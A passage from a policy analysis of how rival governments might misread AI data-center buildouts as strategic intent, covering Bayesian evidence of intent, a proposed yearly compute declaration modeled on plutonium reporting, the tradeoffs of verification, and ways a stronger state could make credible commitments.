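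The harm could be much greater if a government believed that its rival was close to superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that an American project to build it would threaten China's security, and that China might respond by attacking the project or stealing its results. Tighter security would reduce the risk of theft but would probably mean concentrating the work in fewer places, where a single attack could destroy it.

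Patell and Guest give a simple condition for when a rival would attack first. Suppose that a preventive war would cost the rival c, and that an aggressive United States with overwhelming power would cost it V. If p is the probability that the United States will turn out to be aggressive, the rival holds back only as long as:

p ≤ c ÷ V

If domination would be ten times as bad as war for the rival, it attacks once p, its estimate of the probability that the United States has strategic intent, is above 10 percent. Suppose the rival starts at 5 percent and then sees a wave of American data centers. In the earlier illustration, overbuilding was 16 times as likely from a state with strategic intent in normal times, but only about 1.3 times as likely during a boom. If the rival used the boom figure, its estimate would rise to about 7 percent and it would not attack. If it mistakenly used the figure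 for normal times, its estimate would rise to 46 percent and it would attack.

Real governments are more cautious than this model, and a war with a nuclear power could be nearly as bad as domination, which would raise the threshold a great deal. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war over AI is. A government that made the same mistake could also respond less drastically, for example by stealing models, tightening export controls or deploying military AI before testing it properly.

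## What evidence would make the inference stronger?

To avoid mistaking a commercial boom for a military program, a rival has to look for behavior that a boom doesn't explain. The most useful signs are choices that would cost an ordinary investor money. The signs below follow from business reasoning, so their ratings are judgments.

### Choices that lose money

Continuing to invest in AI after a crash is a fairly good sign of strategic intent, but only if the investment lasts. An investor who wants profit usually stops ordering chips once rental prices have collapsed and lenders have withdrawn. A state that keeps ordering for years is paying for something besides revenue, or expects a recovery that private investors do not. A company might also keep investing to gain ground on weaker rivals. In 2023 Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won, yet Samsung invested about 53 trillion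 won, as much as the year before, while other memory makers made deep cuts. A government might keep spending to protect jobs. In 2012, after solar panel prices had collapsed, the Chinese city of Xinyu agreed to repay some debts of LDK Solar, one of its biggest employers.

An owner's refusal to rent out current chips during a shortage, described earlier as a sign of a deliberate reserve, would be better evidence. At the $5.30 per chip-hour implied by SpaceX's contract with Anthropic, an owner who left 50,000 chips idle for a year would give up about $2.3 billion in rent. Operators keep some chips free for sudden demand, and a new site may be waiting for power or for a tenant who has signed but not moved in, but those reasons rarely last a year at a finished site. An observer could test the refusal by having an ordinary company ask to rent the chips at the market price, though a government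 could defeat the test by filling the machines with low-value work.

Paying far above the market price for speed is weak evidence of strategic intent, because companies racing each other routinely do it, as Anthropic did with its short-term computing contracts. Paying for secrecy is somewhat stronger evidence, although it often has ordinary commercial reasons. Developers often buy land through shell companies because publicity raises the price and attracts opponents, and they have good reason to guard their models against theft. But a company that rents out computing has to tell customers that it has capacity, so it is harder to find a commercial reason for an owner to pay to hide a large site from potential customers as well as neighbors.

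An AI developer may concentrate scarce chips at one site and limit what paying customers can use because it expects its next model to earn more than those customers would pay today. The evidence of strategic intent is much stronger if competing companies give up chips to a site that none of them controls, because each would be hurting its own business to help its rivals. A public research supercomputer could be an innocent explanation, although its users would normally publish their work.

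The table turns these judgments into invented rates.

| Observation | States with strategic intent | States without it | Likelihood ratio | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps ordering chips for two years after a crash | 60% | 10% | 6 | Fairly good |
| Turns tenants away for a year during a shortage | 20% | 2% | 10 | Good |
| Pays a large premium for speed | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | Poor |
| Pays a large premium for secrecy | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | Modest |
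| Moves rival companies' scarce chips to one site | 25% | 5% | 5 | Fairly good |

The strongest signs of strategic intent are also rare, so their absence is only weak evidence against it. On these figures, finding no sign of an owner turning tenants away would lower an estimated probability of strategic intent from 10 percent to only about 8 percent.

### Waiting for a bust

A crash would be the best natural test because it would remove the optimism that explains most overbuilding without strategic intent. In the earlier boom example, seeing a state overbuild raised the probability of strategic intent from 10 to 13 percent. With the rates in the table, seeing it keep ordering chips for two years after a crash would raise the probability to 40 percent.

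The test would also not require estimating how much AI an economy could use, because private investors would serve as the comparison. If companies in several countries had stopped ordering chips and one government had not, an observer could ask why that government was still ordering them.

But the evidence would come late. Contracts signed during the boom would oblige builders to carry on, and the largest sites take four or five years to plan and build, so construction would continue for a while whatever anyone intended. New chip orders are a better measure because buyers can cancel or postpone them sooner. If prices collapsed in 2028 and an observer waited two years to rule out a short pause, they would not have an answer until 2030. By then the state would have used the chips it bought in 2026 for most of their working lives.

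Governments also have more reason than companies to spend during a slump. China already presents computing as one of six kinds of infrastructure that support growth, and it would probably want more stimulus after a crash. If Beijing cut spending on other kinds, such as water and gas pipes, but kept buying advanced chips, stimulus would be a less convincing explanation for the chip purchases.

A state with strategic intent might stop building and buy failed companies instead. In 2002, Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong and a Singaporean state-owned company agreed to pay $250 million for control of Global Crossing, a bankrupt fiber company. American security officials worried about Hutchison's ties to Beijing, and Hutchison withdrew the next year. The officials were reacting to who the buyer was, since a bargain price would have attracted any investor. After an AI crash, an observer who watched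 only new construction could miss a government buying data centers for much less than they cost to build.

### Adding up the signs

Several signs together can make a strong case even if none is strong enough alone. To combine them, an observer multiplies the starting odds by each likelihood ratio:

new odds = starting odds × ratio for sign 1 × ratio for sign 2

Using the invented figures above, suppose the starting probability of strategic intent is 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. The state then keeps ordering chips after a crash (a ratio of 6) and pays a large premium for secrecy (a ratio of 2.5). Multiplying the ratios gives 15, which raises the odds to 15 to 9, a probability of about 63 percent.

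Two signs count as separate evidence of intent only if, among states with the same intent, seeing one doesn't make the other more likely. Signs that share a cause fail this condition. For AI, the most obvious example is a subsidy and the idle capacity it produced.

Suppose that 60 percent of states with strategic intent subsidize compute and 30 percent of other states do, a ratio of 2. Suppose also that 80 percent of states with subsidies end up with idle capacity, compared with 10 percent of states without them, whether or not they have strategic intent. Idle capacity then appears in 52 percent of states with strategic intent and 31 percent of the others, a ratio of about 1.7. An observer who multiplied the two ratios would get about 3.4 and raise the probability of strategic intent from 10 to 27 percent.

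Treating the subsidy and the idle capacity as separate evidence would be double counting. Once the observer knows about the subsidy, idle capacity is equally likely with or without strategic intent, so it adds no further evidence of intent. The correct likelihood ratio for the two signs together is 2, which gives a probability of 18 percent.

One sign in the table can also weaken another. If a crash cut the rental price to $1 per chip-hour, the owner of the 50,000 idle chips would give up at most $440 million a year by turning tenants away, and less after subtracting the electricity saved. More owners with innocent motives might then leave chips idle, so the ratio of 10 would no longer apply. An economic sign combines better with a different kind of evidence, such as a military procurement record, which a bad demand forecast could not produce.

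Observers also need to decide in advance which signs to look for. If someone checks 20 independent signs and each appears in 5 percent of innocent states, about 64 percent of innocent states will show at least one.

### A yearly declaration of compute

States that want rivals to understand their intentions correctly could publish more about their computing. Nine governments already agree to declare their civilian plutonium every year under the guidelines in INFCIRC/549, and a compute declaration could use much of the same format.

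| Plutonium declaration | Possible compute declaration |
|---|---|
| Plutonium at reprocessing plants, fuel factories, reactors and other sites | AI chips in storage, installed without power, and running, by type |
| The state's own plutonium held abroad | Chips that the state and its companies own or rent abroad |
| Balance between supply and demand, with working stocks | Chip-hours available, sold to customers, used for research, used by the state, and idle |

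The plutonium guidelines cover only civilian material, but the same chips can do civilian and military work, so a compute declaration would have to report hours of use by type of user, including the armed forces. It would also have to explain any large reserve.

Such a declaration would reveal a large stock of idle chips but could easily miss a secret project. Suppose a country has 1 million advanced chips, which supply 8.76 billion chip-hours a year. It declares 5 billion hours for customers, 2 billion for companies' own research, 0.3 billion for the state and 1.46 billion idle or under repair. The hypothetical Chinese training run described earlier, on 159,000 chips for 104 days, would use about 0.4 billion chip-hours. A government could report those hours as company research or idle time without changing the declared total.

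Parts of the idea are common in proposals for AI treaties. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals, of which seven include a registry of chip locations and five include reports on how owners use their compute. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws a closer nuclear parallel by comparing verified accounts of AI chips to inspectors' accounts of uranium. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that data centers report usage and that an international agency harmonize and monitor national rules.

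A brief search found no proposal for a public yearly declaration modeled on the plutonium guidelines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is probably the nearest match. It is a draft treaty to halt work toward superintelligence, which countries would reach in stages, making voluntary bilateral disclosures in standard formats before any limits apply. Most existing proposals serve treaties that would restrict AI. A declaration on its own might be easier to accept because it would restrict nothing.

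Outsiders could check some of what a company declares about its AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had matched only 15 percent of the chips to particular facilities, partly because it looked only for large sites. A company's declared total would therefore be easier to check than its declared locations.

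Even a false declaration could be useful, because it would give observers specific claims to investigate. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that when the IAEA asked states to explain suspicious activity, some gave answers it could disprove and others refused to answer. AI inspectors would have less physical evidence, because data centers leave no obvious equivalent of the distinctive uranium particles that centrifuges scatter.

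The hardest claim to check is that a count of AI chips is complete. In *Part III*, the last of three reports on security hardware for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect that a census could find most existing chips fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold them. But they think it would be very difficult to prove that a government has no secret data center, partly because the government could make companies falsify their records.

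A government can also make the purpose of its compute easier to judge by choosing where to put it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises against building AI data centers inside sensitive military facilities, where inspectors would have trouble getting in. The US Army's plans for data centers at Fort Bliss and Dugway conflict with this advice.

The United States and China are discussing less than this. According to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), the US Treasury secretary said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models and keeping humans in command, and had agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. The list did not include declaring compute. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*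 (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

### What verification gives away

More detailed checks would make a declaration more believable, but they would also expose secrets. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that these two effects reinforce each other. His test case is an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors confirm the declarations.

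To confirm that a run stayed within its declared size, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what work they are doing. The monitor could also learn from this how fast the country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Even a series of simple compliance reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival could infer later by using better AI to analyze the stored data.

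A state that fears such leaks shares less. The other side is then less certain about compliance and asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Daley concludes that better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach, because the tools that detect violations are also good at extracting secrets.

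He takes part of the argument from the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they couldn't derive either number. Each government had made a political decision about how much doubt to accept, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

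Daley's argument applies less to a yearly declaration of national totals, because figures that are months old and cover a whole country would reveal little about any one laboratory. For the same reason, they would reassure a suspicious rival much less than monitoring would, and the rival might soon ask for details.

Engineers hope to get around this by having hardware report how a data center uses its chips without revealing the work itself. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three technical methods:

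- Security features inside a chip could record traces of its activity for confidential analysis.
- Network taps that both sides have vetted could intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
- Power meters and other sensors could estimate how much computing a site has done, while a small trusted cluster reruns parts of the declared work to check that the results match.

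If the declared jobs were genuine but accounted for much less computing than the sensor readings indicated, the operator would have to explain the rest. These methods could also let inspectors run agreed tests on a model and its data without copying them, which might show whether a supposedly civilian model had been trained for military tasks. The governments would first have to agree on which test results counted as military.

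Most of this is not ready yet. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews would be ready sooner, but their value depends on how loyal the people involved are and how well they lie. Each government would also have to trust equipment that its rival may have tampered with. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished security devices. If inspectors tested one in every 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

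Daley wants designers to meet a requirement he calls "filterability", which means separating evidence of compliance from everything else a monitor might learn, in a way the inspected state can check. He thinks no one has proven that this can be done for advanced computing against a determined state. He also limits his argument to cases where both governments want advance warning of each other's progress. A government that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival.

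### Promises from a state that may become much stronger

Declarations and monitoring could show what a state is doing now. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival if it later became strong enough to do so. Installment costs would be no more persuasive than sunk costs, which an aggressive state would also pay.

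Tying hands could work in principle. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive state gains V from dominating its rivals and pays a penalty m if it breaks a promise not to. It keeps the promise only if:

m ≥ V

If the penalty is that large, restrained and aggressive states will both make the promise and keep it. The rival still can't tell which kind of state it faces, but it no longer needs to, because the penalty outweighs the gains from aggression.

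It is hard to find a large enough penalty for breaking a promise. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Today, voters, allies and rivals can still punish a state that breaks its promises. If the United States gained a decisive lead in AI, its voters might not object to a broken promise that benefited them, and other countries might no longer be able to retaliate. Financial penalties that look enormous now could also seem trivial if AI made the country far richer. Its officials' past conduct would be a poor guide to their future conduct, because none of them has ever held so much power.

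Reducible costs don't rely on reputation. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. One million chips at $30,000 each would be worth $30 billion. They would have to be worth more than 600 times as much to deter an aggressive government that valued domination at $20 trillion, and that government might also try to capture the chips during the attack.

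The data centers that Chinese companies lease abroad already work a little like such a deposit. Because the companies went abroad for chips and customers, the leases are weak evidence of Beijing's restraint, but they give Beijing a little more to lose.

A more ambitious option, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make domination impossible instead of expensive. For example, the United States could build only AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons or that reliably refuse to. Developers can't yet guarantee either. Rivals would also need proof that no unrestricted system existed in secret, and that a restricted system would not help build an unrestricted successor.

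Some weaker measures are available now. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike with AI-enabled weapons, and the Pentagon could stop using the secrecy rules that let it hide some weapons programs from most members of Congress. Even these measures could backfire, because new rules for AI weapons might lead rivals to think such weapons are close.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful if rivals are merely uncertain about American intentions, since a small reassurance could then be enough. In the earlier example, a rival attacked once it put the chance of American aggression above 10 percent. Suppose it starts at 12 percent and then sees a signal that all restrained governments and 80 percent of aggressive ones would send. The rival lowers its estimate to 9.8 percent and does not attack.
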